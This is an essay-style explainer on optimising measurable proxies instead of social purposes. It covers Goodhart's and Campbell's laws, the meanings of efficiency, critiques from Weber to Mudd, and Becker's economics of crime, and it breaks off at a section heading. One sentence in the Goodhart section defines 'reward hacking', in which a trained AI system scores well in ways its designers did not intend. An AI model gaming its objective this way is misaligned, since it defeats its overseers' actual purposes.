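# Optimising measurable proxies in place of social purposes

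## What does it mean to optimise a proxy instead of a purpose?

Optimising means searching the available actions for the one that scores highest on a stated measure. Engineers optimise the shape of a wing, firms optimise their prices, and governments try to optimise hospitals and schools. Since the 1970s social scientists, and more recently philosophers and computer scientists, have objected that the number people pursue may not be what they, or anyone else, had reason to want. This objection uses several terms that are easy to confuse.

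An objective function is the formula that gives each outcome its score. Textbooks on mathematical optimisation usually state a problem in one line: minimise *f*₀(*x*) subject to *fᵢ*(*x*) ≤ *bᵢ*, where *x* is the action to choose, *f*₀ is the objective function, and the remaining functions express limits such as a budget. *Efficiency Is the Enemy*, a set of Stanford course notes, points out that these textbooks contain almost nothing on how to turn a real problem into that line. Someone first has to decide who is acting, what they want to raise or lower, which actions they could take, and what limits they face. The mathematics starts only after these decisions, and it will find the best answer even to a badly chosen question.

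The purpose of an activity is what the people it is meant to serve think it is for. Purposes are often hard to measure, so people use a measurable quantity, called a proxy, in their place. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare, and citation counts for good research. He also notes that proxies are useful because they let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. Efficiency, in its ordinary sense, means getting the most of a stated output from given inputs, so it always depends on which output someone has chosen.

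### One crew and two calls

Suppose a small town runs an ambulance service with a single crew. The purpose of the service is to keep people alive and relieve their pain. The council cannot easily measure that from month to month, so it judges the service by the average time between a call and the crew's arrival.

One evening two calls come in together. A man three minutes' drive from the station has sprained his wrist, and a woman nine minutes' drive from the station has gone into cardiac arrest. The drive between them also takes nine minutes, and the crew spends ten minutes with each patient. If the crew goes to the woman first, it reaches her after 9 minutes and the man after 28. If it goes to the man first, it reaches him after 3 minutes and the woman after 22. Suppose that half of cardiac-arrest patients survive when help comes after 9 minutes and a tenth survive when it comes after 22,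 and that the town has a hundred such evenings a year.

| Arrangement | Minutes to the sprain | Minutes to the cardiac arrest | Average | Cardiac patients surviving, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crew, urgent call first | 28 | 9 | 18.5 | 50 |
| One crew, nearest call first | 3 | 22 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Two crews | 3 | 9 | 6 | 50 |

A dispatcher who has one crew and optimises the average wait will send it to the nearest call. The average falls by about a third and forty more people die each year, even though nobody has cheated and every time in the log is accurate. The average falls because the man's wait shortens by 25 minutes while the woman's lengthens by 13, and every minute has the same weight in the average.

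The last row shows why the average looked like a sensible choice. Compared with a single crew that puts urgent calls first, a second crew lowers the average to 6 minutes and leaves nobody worse off. But reordering the calls can also lower the average, with very bad results, and the council cannot tell from the average alone which change lowered it. This failure, in which the number no longer tracks the purpose it stands for, is the *wrong measure*. Neth and others have studied mathematically when maximising a proxy leads to it.

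*On Efficiency*, an essay on software and markets, gives the rule of thumb that optimisation always has a particular target, and that whatever the target leaves out tends to suffer more as the problem gets harder. The council's target left out urgency, which the council could restore by weighting life-threatening calls more heavily or by counting survivors.

### A contractor that keeps what it saves

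Suppose the council now pays for two crews and hands the whole service to a contractor for a fixed fee of £2 million a year. Experienced staff cost the contractor £1.8 million, which leaves its owners £200,000. The contractor then replaces them with less experienced staff who cost £1.5 million, so the owners keep £500,000. The ambulances still arrive after 3 and 9 minutes, but the new crews make more mistakes after they arrive, and the number of cardiac patients who survive drops from 50 to 40.

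The owners wanted profit, the accounts measure profit to the pound, and profit went up, so the proxy did not fail them. But the pursuit of profit harmed the patients. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The term *wrong beneficiary* describes cases where pursuing a number achieves one party's purpose but harms others.

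Either failure can occur without the other. The dispatcher, the council and the residents all wanted the same thing but failed to get it because the measure was wrong. Patients died under the contractor even though it measured its profit perfectly. A better formula can repair the council's average, but a more exact profit figure would not help the patients and might help the owners find further savings. To protect the patients, the council would have to change what it pays the contractor for, constrain how the contractor staffs its ambulances, or take the service back.

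Both cases can be described as the same failure if profit is treated as a poor proxy for patients' survival, but that description leaves out whether the people who chose the number would regret its effects. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) classifies some cases in roughly this way. Its catalogue of failed proxies includes company profit as a proxy for prosperity and wellbeing, with the market as the "regulator", the paper's word for whatever pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting others. If we credit the market with a purpose like that, the contractor's case does become one of a wrong measure, and it is natural for the council to see it that way. But a reformer also needs to know who would regret the effects, because the council would, while the owners might not, and showing the owners the death figures would then change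 nothing.

Both failures appear together in Stockholm County's ambulance market. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) studies the years 2009 to 2016, when private firms on five-year contracts ran ambulances alongside a public provider. Dispatchers chose an ambulance without regard to who owned it. The paper compares patients who called from the same block, an area of about 190 by 140 metres, so whether a private or a public crew came was nearly random.

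The private ambulances cost less and reached patients 7 percent faster, but their patients were 1.4 percent more likely to die within three years. That is a rise of 0.42 percentage points on a baseline of 31 percent, which Knutsson and Tyrefors put at about 420 additional deaths for each year of service. The county could fine a firm whose crews were slow to set off (they had 90 seconds in an emergency), but it set no fines for deaths or other health outcomes. Private crews left 32 percent more patients at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors attribute the difference to private firms' longer hours, greater use of temporary staff and less on-the-job training, though some of their staffing comparisons lack statistical power.

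The county had chosen to measure speed, which missed much of what patients needed, and it paid the firms a nearly fixed sum, which gave them a reason to save on staff. Taxpayers shared in the savings because the lowest bid won the contract. But on a conservative estimate, the lost years of healthy life were worth a quarter of the service's total cost, considerably more than outsourcing had saved. Patients in an emergency cannot choose their ambulance, and Knutsson and Tyrefors caution that the result may not carry over to markets where customers can judge quality for themselves.

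### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The best-known statements of the wrong-measure problem came from two very different fields in the mid-1970s. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how governments should evaluate social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely the statistic is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This principle, known as Campbell's law, covers damage to both the number and the activity. The ambulance town suffers only damage to the activity, since its log stays accurate.

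Campbell called his evidence mostly anecdotal and vouched for the law only in the United States. In one of his anecdotes, people in Chicago trusted the census but not the voting figures, even though vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote, so few people had a reason to corrupt it.

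Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about monetary control. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the quantity of money to hold down inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. Britain changed its system in 1971, and Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984) described the experience that followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 the old relationships between money and income had broken down in many countries. The oil shock and the inflation of those years explained part of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the very measures that central banks had targeted.

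At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart said that a regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by authorities who want to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings in 1976, identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first to mention what became Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law*, his own account, which a central-banking blog reposted in 2018, he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and says that others turned it into a serious part of social science. He also makes a point that most later versions omit, that authorities may ignore manipulation of a target they set because they want to be able to show that it has been met.

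The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the spread of audit in British universities. She was restating Keith Hoskin, who had put the law in similar words a year earlier. Her version is shorter, blunter and much broader than Goodhart's, which described a tendency in statistical relationships used for control. Taken literally, Strathern's wording is too strong even for the ambulance town, where the average still improves when the council buys a second crew. John and colleagues prefer the term "proxy failure", meaning that the proxy and the goal diverge, perhaps only partly.

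Their opening example shows how far a measure can diverge from its purpose once people respond to the target. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid residents for every rat's tail they delivered. Tails arrived by the thousand, but officials soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents had begun to breed rats for the bounty. The ambulance dispatcher only reordered real calls, whereas the rat breeders produced more of what the officials were counting. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, complain that people use the name "Goodhart's law" for several distinct failures like these. Computer scientists now use the name too, alongside their own term "reward hacking", which describes a trained system scoring well in a way its designers did not intend.

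Whether Campbell or Goodhart came first is disputed. Campbell's paper appeared in December 1976, after the Sydney conference, but he had presented a version of it in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, fourteen months before Goodhart spoke. The researcher Jeff Rodamar has argued that Campbell has priority because versions of his law go back to 1969. John and colleagues trace related ideas to the sociologist Robert Merton in 1940. The answer depends partly on which idea is being dated, since Campbell's claim about corruption under pressure differs slightly from Goodhart's claim about statistical relationships under control.

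### Three meanings of efficiency

Auditors and economists use the word "efficiency" in three senses. The everyday sense is output per unit of input. The UK National Audit Office's *General principles* uses the word this way and distinguishes it from economy, which means spending less, and from effectiveness, which compares the actual results of spending with the intended ones. Whether a change improves efficiency in this sense depends on which output is counted. When the invented contractor hires cheaper staff, its cost per call answered falls from £9,000 to £7,500, but its cost per cardiac patient saved rises from £36,000 to £37,500.

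An arrangement is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. A change that benefits some people and harms no one is a Pareto improvement. Hiring the cheaper staff is not a Pareto improvement, because patients lose. But once the contractor has made the switch, going back would cost its owners £300,000 a year. If the council cannot compensate them, the arrangement in which ten more patients die each year is also Pareto efficient.

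Economists wanted a looser test because almost every real policy harms somebody. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* traces this test to an argument about Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports. Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if one treated everyone as equal in some sense, and Lionel Robbins held that economists had no justification for doing so. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that no such comparison was necessary, because it was enough that the gainers could more than compensate the losers.

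John Hicks defended a similar test in the same year, and a change that passes it is now called a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. Suppose that a developer would gain £3 million from building on the site of the town's ambulance station, and that the residents nearby would accept £1 million in return for longer waits. The developer could pay them and still be £2 million ahead, so the move passes the test, even if the developer pays them nothing. This is why economists also call such a change a "potential Pareto improvement", as the reference article *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains. Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) document that Pareto himself argued in 1894 that compensation should count only if someone actually carries it out, so he would not have accepted the test.

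The looser Kaldor-Hicks test does not always favour the party doing the harm. *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias* gives the example of a rule against toxic waste, which costs the polluter money and so is not a Pareto improvement. The rule may still pass the Kaldor-Hicks test if the people it protects gain enough to be able to compensate the polluter. The article also notes that neither test identifies a single efficient policy. Many competing policies can pass, and they may benefit quite different people.

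## Is efficiency a purpose, or only a way of serving one?

All three senses of efficiency leave someone to decide what counts as a gain. Critics in sociology, public administration, economics and philosophy have built an argument on this point. It has four steps:

1. Efficiency is the ratio of a useful output to the inputs that produce it.
2. Every real process has many effects, so someone has to choose which of them count as output and how much each is worth.
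3. The ratio cannot justify that choice, because nobody can calculate it until someone has made the choice.
4. So the fact that a process is efficient does not show that it is good.

The definition at the start fits the everyday sense of efficiency better than the Pareto sense, and some defenders of efficiency use this difference in their arguments. Even in engineering, it is hard to deny that measuring efficiency requires choosing which output to count. An electric motor turns electricity into motion and heat. No energy disappears, so every motor would be 100 percent efficient if both counted as output. A motor is 90 percent efficient only because its buyer wants motion and regards the heat as a loss, while someone buying a fan heater wants the heat.

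In *Inefficiency is bad, actually* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow imagines a Martian watching a long grocery shop queue through a telescope. The Martian could not tell whether the queue was efficient. The shop may have saved more in wages than it lost in customers who gave up, but a mother in the queue may have missed her child's insulin dose and then spent thousands on an emergency visit.

The ratio is not enough to settle the question. Suppose a clinic has ten hours of a doctor's time and three ways to use them.

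| Plan | Patients seen | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| A: short appointments | 60 | 24 |
| B: long appointments | 40 | 30 |
| C: short appointments, with a nurse's notes ready beforehand | 60 | 30 |

Plan A is more efficient if the output is patients seen, and plan B is more efficient if the output is problems resolved. If the clinic cares about both, and a resolved problem is worth *w* visits, then A scores 60 + 24*w* and B scores 40 + 30*w*, so B wins when *w* is greater than 3⅓. The table does not give the value of *w*. But plan C beats both A and B for any positive *w*, provided the nurse had time to spare, and much of the case for efficiency rests on plans like C.

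The clinic could try to calculate *w* by working out how much healthy life each visit and each resolved problem adds, and then pick the plan that adds the most. But healthy life is then the output, and someone could ask why the clinic should count that rather than, say, patients' comfort. Technology and Society's *Efficiency Versus Creativity as Organizing Principles of Socio-Technical Systems* (2019) recalls Aristotle's view that a chain of means has to end in something people want for its own sake. Efficiency is therefore not the reason people want it.

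On this view, efficiency is still valuable whenever the output is worth having. But as Rob Reich, Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein, who teach at Stanford, write in a Time extract from their 2021 book *System Error*, the efficient pursuit of a malicious goal makes the world worse. They also list cases where people deliberately go slowly, such as speed bumps near schools and judges who tell juries to take their time. These examples are weaker evidence. Speed bumps look inefficient only if the output being counted is drivers' speed. A council that installs them wants fewer injured children, and they may be a cheap way to get that, in which case they are efficient.

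One can still dispute the claim that efficiency never justifies the choice of output. Some outputs may be so widely useful that almost everyone has reason to want more of them, and some changes, like plan C, may improve every output.

### Weber's two kinds of rationality

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (English translation 1947), the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished formal from substantive rationality, a distinction that underlies many later versions of the argument. An economy is formally rational to the extent that people can, and do, express its provision for their needs in numbers. It is substantively rational to the extent that it provides adequately for a given group of people, judged by some set of ultimate values. Weber wrote that money is, from a purely technical point of view, the most "efficient" means of economic accounting, so an economy that calculates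 in money has the highest formal rationality. Formal calculation alone cannot show whether that economy also provides well for people.

Weber calls an economy substantively rational if it serves some set of ultimate values, whether or not those values are good. His examples include social equality, but also a hierarchy of classes and the power of a state, particularly in war. He said he was not making value judgements. An economy could be substantively rational by the values of a conquering king and still ruin the peasants who feed his army. Weber's distinction between formal and substantive rationality therefore supports the claim that someone must choose the end, but it does not help anyone choose a good one.

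The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who edited the translation, explains in his introduction why Weber expected the two kinds of rationality to conflict. Precise accounting needs market prices, which come out of competition, and nobody can guarantee that the outcome of competition will match anyone's values. Calculating profit precisely also requires strict discipline inside the firm and secure control of its materials, premises and labour. And producers respond to effective demand, which is what people can pay for, regardless of what people need. Parsons gives the example of research that depends on private gifts, where the money universities receive need not reflect how much society values their work.

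But Weber did not think a society could simply give up calculation for the sake of its values. According to Parsons, he concluded that central planners could not allocate a complex economy's resources rationally, because the prices they assigned would be too arbitrary to calculate with. If he was right, a government that abolished market prices to serve its purposes better would find it hard to know what serving them cost.

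### Ellul and "carelessly examined ends"

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul extended Weber's ideas in a 1954 book, published in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. His subject was "technique", which he defined as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity (quoted in EBSCO's research guide). Technique includes machines, but also filing systems, propaganda campaigns and the habit of looking for the best procedure.

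Robert Merton, who in 1940 had described how officials come to treat rules as ends, wrote the foreword to Ellul's *The Technological Society*. He called modern civilisation "committed to the quest for continually improved means to carelessly examined ends". *Technique and Control*, a recent study of Ellul, quotes the line and adds that Merton agreed with Ellul on the cause. Both men thought technique spread through an impersonal social process that favoured planning, centralisation and efficiency, and neither blamed wicked companies or governments.

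Ellul and Merton made a historical claim, that modern societies have largely stopped examining the ends they choose. This goes well beyond the four steps, which show only that someone has to choose an end, and logic cannot establish it. Reviewers attacked the claim, and *Technique and Control* describes several of their objections. Howard Falk denied in 1965 that technique had escaped human control. Rupert Hall complained in the same year that Ellul piled up evidence against technique and cited none in its favour. John Coleman, looking back in 2012, admired Ellul's book but thought it left too little room for people to withdraw their consent, as they do in revolutions.

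Ellul answered that his critics should have asked whether his analysis fitted the facts, not whether it was gloomy. That is a fair reply to the charge of pessimism, but it does not address Coleman's point. If nobody can choose the ends that a society pursues, criticising the choice is of little use. Ellul seems to have seen this, since he urged readers to resist technique in their own work and families, though he offered no general solution.

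### Can an official be efficient without choosing ends?

In the 1940s American scholars of public administration hoped to make it a science, with efficiency as its standard. Herbert Simon defined that standard carefully in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). If two options cost the same, an administrator should choose the one that better achieves the organisation's objectives, and if they achieve them equally well, the administrator should choose the cheaper one. Simon did not claim that this test could supply the objectives. He thought that every decision rests on premises about both facts and values, and that an analyst can separate them. In a democracy the legislature would supply most of the values, and officials would look for the best means.

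Dwight Waldo, a political scientist, attacked the faith in efficiency in *The Administrative State* (1948). He argued that efficiency made no sense as a value until someone said what it was for, and that writers who presented it as neutral had relied on their own political values without saying so. Waldo and Herbert Simon clashed in the *American Political Science Review* in 1952. Waldo denied that any class of decisions was purely factual, because deciding means choosing between alternatives, and choosing involves values. Simon replied with some scorn that this was loose reasoning.

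Both men accepted that efficiency depends on ends, but they disagreed about whether an official can pursue it without settling some of those ends. In the ambulance example, if the council's only aim is to keep people alive, which call the crew should answer first is a factual question, and Simon's division of labour works well. But the council also wants to relieve pain. If one caller has a small chance of dying and another is in agony, and the council hasn't said how much risk of death it would accept to end an hour of agony, the dispatcher has to decide and so sets the value of *w*, even if the log records the decision as routine.

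In his 1990 article *Equity versus Efficiency*, the British economist Julian Le Grand argued that equity can be a primary objective, something a society wants in itself. Efficiency is secondary, because it describes how well an arrangement achieves the primary objectives, whatever they are. On his account, economists are mistaken when they describe a trade-off between equity and efficiency, as they often do, because they are treating the two as objectives of the same kind.

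Suppose a tax cut raises national income by 2 percent and widens the gap between rich and poor. Many economists would say the government had given up some equity for efficiency. On Le Grand's account, it had given up some equity for income, and someone should defend income as an objective that competes with equity. The wording matters because few people want to argue against efficiency, but anyone can ask whether 2 percent more income is worth the wider gap. An economist could answer that "efficiency" in this debate is only shorthand for total income. That is often true, but then the shorthand hides the government's choice to value income.

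### Hume, Kant and the optimisation mindset

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein think that computer scientists learn in their training to overlook the choice of goals. Courses usually give students a problem already stated in computational form and ask for the best solution, and one Stanford colleague tells students that everything in life is an optimisation problem. Their book opens with Soylent, a powdered meal replacement whose inventor saw shopping, cooking and washing up as inefficient ways of feeding himself. He was right if only nutrients, time and money count, but most people also want pleasure and company from a meal.

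Reich and his two co-authors distinguish a "bad proxy", or wrong measure, from a "success disaster", in which people achieve their objective but damage other things of value. Farmers once needed 55 days to raise a chicken for slaughter and now need 35. This is a great success measured in meat per day, but Reich and his co-authors blame factory farming for harming the climate and increasing the risk of pandemics. Much of that harm falls on people who neither raise chickens nor eat them, so a success disaster can also have the wrong beneficiary. The question of who benefits also arises in public services. Technology and Society asks what kind of efficiency a hospital is optimising, and for whom, when it discharges patients early to protect its performance figures, and answers that it is certainly not for the patients.

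The philosopher Sasha Mudd puts the argument in terms of an older disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant in *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation* (*Aeon*, October 2026). Hume held that desires set our ends and reason finds the means. Kant thought that reason could also judge whether an end was worth pursuing. Mudd argues that much of the field of artificial intelligence follows Hume, since it judges a system by how well it achieves goals that come from outside. According to Mark Neely's summary in *Boards ask how a model performs* (2026), Mudd thinks this leaves the question of which ends are worth pursuing, unnoticed, to whoever controls the objective function, and that ends which cannot be justified openly are covertly built into the system's design.

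Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, praised its account of both philosophers but rejected its conclusion. He also thought that Mudd should have discussed Hume's moral sense, the feelings of approval and disapproval that Hume counted among the passions. A follower of Hume can appeal to these feelings to condemn a contractor who lets patients die, because most people care about strangers' lives and disapprove of those who do not. So the four steps do not depend on Kant. Hume could accept all of them, since he denied that reason alone could justify any end.

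Hume and Kant disagree about whether someone who doesn't care about others is being irrational. Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Kant would say that a person with that preference was reasoning badly. A critic needs something like Kant's view to call some ends irrational, and not only cruel or unpopular, but doesn't need it to show that efficiency leaves the choice of ends open.

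Mudd makes a more radical objection in *Beyond Technocentrism*, a November 2026 paper that SmarterArticles' *The Output Standard* (2026) describes at length. A ratio of output to input improves when people spend less time and effort on the same output. In learning and writing, she argues, the effort is part of what is valuable, because people acquire judgement only by exercising it. A machine may be able to write the same essay as a student in a few seconds, but that does not show whether the student is educated.

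SmarterArticles supports her with a trial published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues. About a thousand Turkish school pupils practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with no AI. Pupils who used ordinary GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher in practice than those with no AI, but 17 percent lower in a later exam taken without AI. The version that gave hints largely removed this harm.

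The trial shows clearly that practice scores were a poor measure of learning. It gives less support to Mudd's claim that the process is itself part of the good, because the researchers detected the harm through another output, exam scores. Someone who cares only about outputs could accept the result and use exam scores instead of practice scores. Testing Mudd's claim properly would require asking whether a pupil who gained the same abilities without effort would be missing something, which exam scores cannot show.

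### What is growth for?

National statistics raise the same problem on a larger scale, because someone had to decide what to count as a country's output. Simon Kuznets produced early estimates of American national income in the 1930s. In *GDP: A Brief but Affectionate History* (2014), the economist Diane Coyle describes how he wanted the figure to reflect welfare and would have left out armaments and most advertising. Governments preparing for war wanted to know how much the economy could produce, so they counted military spending, and their version prevailed. In *The Measure of Progress* (2025), Coyle argues that a framework from the 1940s now describes the economy poorly.

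The economist Mariana Mazzucato complained on a podcast in September 2026 that the pursuit of efficiency and growth is not specific enough. Doctorow, who reports the conversation, adds an example from housing. A city with high rents needs more homes, but if it counts only new flats, it may end up with half-finished investment flats that nobody wants to live in. He would like "productivity" to mean making more of the things we need, such as heat pumps and medical services. This would mean choosing openly what to produce, which is hard because people disagree about what they need. Total output has an advantage as a measure because it can rise without that agreement.

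### Replies in defence of efficiency

The simplest defence of efficiency as a value in its own right is that waste harms every purpose. A nurse who spends an hour on a useless form cannot spend that hour on the hospital's purpose, whatever it is, so people with very different aims can all object to the form. They are right to object, but waste harms only the purposes of the person whose resources are wasted. A burglar who fails at half of his break-ins is inefficient, but his neighbours have no reason to want him to be more efficient.

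People also disagree about what counts as waste. Before the pandemic, many firms kept low stocks and few spare staff, and their accounts showed a saving. Doctorow describes the result as a society with a weakened immune system, because people needed that spare capacity when supplies failed. A stockpile of masks is useful in an epidemic but may sit unused for years before one, so whether it was efficient to keep the masks depends on how many years one counts and how likely one thought an epidemic was.

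Doctorow makes this criticism, but he titled his essay *Inefficiency is bad, actually* for a political reason. Before the late 1970s, he argues, Americans opposed monopolies because they feared the power of large companies. Chicago School economists, known for their confidence in markets, then persuaded regulators to ask only whether a merger was efficient, so anyone who opposed an "efficient" merger seemed to be campaigning for waste. Critics who praise inefficiency accept their opponents' definition of the word and are likely to lose. He wants them to stop arguing about whether a monopolist is efficient and return to its power, which he thinks no amount of efficiency makes safe. His advice fits the four steps well, since they give no reason to praise waste and allow that an efficient merger can still be bad.

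The case for efficiency is stronger when a change is a Pareto improvement, because people then need to agree on very little about ends. In the clinic, a doctor who values long consultations and a manager who values short queues could disagree about plans A and B but would both choose plan C, because they need to agree only that more of each output is better than less. The argument's claim that someone must fix the worth of each output does not apply here, because plan C ranks first for every positive value of *w*.

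Such cases occur, and a reformer should look for them first. But once the clinic has adopted plan C, any further change may require it to give up some visits to resolve more problems, which would revive the old dispute. The agreement also depends on a full list of outputs. If the nurse who prepares the notes has to stay an hour late each evening, plan C is no longer better for everyone.

Around 1980, Richard Posner, an American legal scholar and later a judge, proposed that courts should maximise society's wealth, meaning the value of everything in it, measured by what people would pay for things they lack or accept for things they own. He thought this was a better moral standard than happiness because a utilitarian must count a thief's pleasure as a gain, whereas people in a market must offer owners something in return for what they want. The pursuit of wealth therefore encourages people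 to be useful to one another. Posner also argued that people who lose under a wealth-maximising rule have in a sense consented to it, because they expected to gain from such rules overall, much as someone who buys a lottery ticket consents to the risk of losing.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied with an example in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, with no payment. Society's wealth has risen by $1, because the book now belongs to the person who would pay more for it. Dworkin thought the society was not better off in any respect. In a second version, the transfer still raises wealth by $1, but Derek is poor and ill, loves the book, and would sell it only because he needs medicine, while Amartya is rich and will probably never read it.

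The example passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, since Amartya could pay Derek $2 and still be ahead. It succeeds as an objection to the claim that wealth is valuable in itself. Posner's supporters can fairly reply that nobody proposes to hand out books this way, and that a legal system that raises wealth over thousands of cases will probably leave most people with better food, houses and medicine. But this reply defends wealth as a means to those goods, which makes wealth a proxy, and one would have to check who receives the goods. By 1990, in *The Problems of Jurisprudence*, Posner himself was defending wealth maximisation mainly on practical grounds.

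The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath gives efficiency a moral role without treating wealth as the goal. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that citizens of a modern society, who disagree deeply about how to live, can still agree that it is better if some people gain and nobody loses. Under the right conditions, competition between profit-seeking firms produces Pareto-efficient outcomes, and for Heath this is why society allows firms to seek profit. He concludes that a firm should not profit from failures of those conditions, for instance by polluting or by exploiting customers who cannot judge what they are buying, even where the law permits it.

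This standard condemns the hypothetical ambulance contractor, which made its extra £300,000 because the council could not see that the new crews were worse. So a standard of efficiency can show that some of a firm's profits are wrongful, which the four steps might not lead one to expect. Heath can say this because he means Pareto efficiency and gives a moral reason for caring about it, which is that people with different aims can all accept it. Defining efficiency as the ratio of output to input does not supply that reason.

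Heath leaves the distribution of wealth mostly to the state, so a firm could meet his standard in a very unequal society. A manager who wants to follow the standard will also not always be able to tell which action serves efficiency. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that when an economy departs from the conditions for efficiency in several ways, correcting one of them can make matters worse. For example, a polluting monopolist may produce less than a competitive industry would, so breaking it up could increase pollution.

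### Is "confusion" the right charge?

Critics often suggest that people who optimise a number are mistaken about what matters. In the conference paper *From Technocentrism to Humanism*, Mudd warns that machine learning threatens social virtues by "confusing us about the nature and value of human intelligence". Merton's phrase "carelessly examined" suggests neglect rather than confusion. But some people have carefully examined the number they maximise and want it.

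Reich, Sahami and Weinstein quote an internal Facebook memo from 2016 in which Andrew Bosworth, a vice president, wrote that the company believed so deeply in connecting people that anything that connected more of them more often was "*de facto* good". He called this "the ugly truth". Bosworth seems to have known that growth had drawbacks and to have defended it anyway, since someone who had mistaken growth for a social benefit would have had no reason to call the belief ugly.

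Reich and his co-authors describe a dinner in Silicon Valley where guests discussed founding a small state to maximise scientific and technical progress. When Reich asked whether it would be a democracy, someone said no, because democracy was too slow and held science back. The speaker understood that the plan meant giving up democracy and was willing to do so. One can object that science does not need a dictator, or that the future citizens ought to have a say, but neither objection is that the speaker confused a measure with a purpose.

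In many organisations nobody has deliberately chosen what a system should optimise. Neely, who advises companies on governance, describes a team that picks a metric because it is easy to measure and a supplier that ships a default objective. The trial succeeds by that measure, and eighteen months later nobody can say who chose it. He recommends that executives be able to name each system's objective, who chose it, which trade-offs they accepted and when they will review it. This would be a good deal of help to a company that never consciously chose its objective, but it would do little about the contractor's owners, who could answer every question without changing what they do.

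So the argument from means and ends persuades only some of the people it is aimed at. It can change the mind of a manager who believes that efficiency is good in itself, but the contractor's owners need not believe this. They do have to persuade others, and the word "efficient" helps them do it, much as it helped the economists in Doctorow's account of merger policy. The owners can truthfully tell the council that the cost of each call has fallen by a sixth. A councillor who takes this for an improvement in the service is confusing a means with an end.

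## How can an outcome be optimal for a criminal or a state and bad for society?

The contractor's owners in the ambulance example knew what they wanted and got it, as do many criminals and rulers. Economists have studied criminals and rulers with the tools they use for firms, which lets them work out how far one party's best outcome is from the best outcome for everyone, and why.

### Becker's model of crime

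The American economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from the best other use of his time. Criminals in this model have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. If *Y* is what an offence brings in, *p* is the chance of conviction and *f* is the punishment expressed in money, the offender's expected utility is

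*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*)

where *U* is how much he values a given sum. Take a burglar who expects to make £600, has a one in ten chance of conviction, and would regard the sentence as equivalent to losing £4,000. If he doesn't mind risk, the burglary is worth £600 − £400 = £200 to him, and he will commit it unless he could earn more than that honestly in the same time.

Becker then asked how many offences a society should permit. He answered by adding up the losses that crime causes:

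*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *bpfO*

Here *O* is the number of offences, *D* is the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of punishing them, and *b* is the cost to society of each pound's worth of punishment. For a fine, *b* is about zero, because someone else receives the money. For prison it is more than one, because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers also pay the guards.

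The number of offences that minimises *L* is usually not zero. Suppose a town with no police patrols has 100 burglaries a year, each doing net damage of £1,000. Each patrol costs £20,000 a year and halves the number of burglaries. Ignoring the cost of punishment, the total loss is £100,000 with no patrols, £70,000 with one, £65,000 with two and £72,500 with three. The town does best with two patrols and 25 burglaries, because a third patrol would cost £20,000 and prevent only £12,500 of damage. Fisher (2014), in *Economic Analysis of Criminal Law*, calls this aim optimal rather than maximal deterrence.

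This argument depends only on expense, so even someone who saw nothing good in burglary could stop at two patrols. Becker's formula also permits some offences for a more controversial reason, which is that *D* subtracts what offenders gain. If enforcement cost nothing and every offence did more harm than good, the optimum under his formula would be no crime. But if an offender gains more than others lose, as when a driver breaks the speed limit to get an injured passenger to hospital, society is better off under the formula if the offence goes ahead.

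Becker meant his model to cover traffic offences and tax evasion as well as burglary, which makes the subtraction easier to understand. In *Whom Should We Punish, and How?*, Hylton (2018) contrasts Becker's view, that offenders should bear the harm they cause, with the eighteenth-century view of Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham that punishment should take away the offender's gain. In Hylton's example, a railway that has to compensate accident victims will close if the accidents cost more than the trains are worth, and will keep running otherwise.

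Economists' estimates of how strongly offenders respond to punishment still vary widely. MacLeod and Rivera (2024) offer one explanation in *Positive Incentives*. Someone who has to raise a fixed sum each week for rent or drugs may steal more often when the police make each theft less profitable. In that case, tougher enforcement would increase crime, and giving the person an income would reduce it.

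### Should the thief's gain count?

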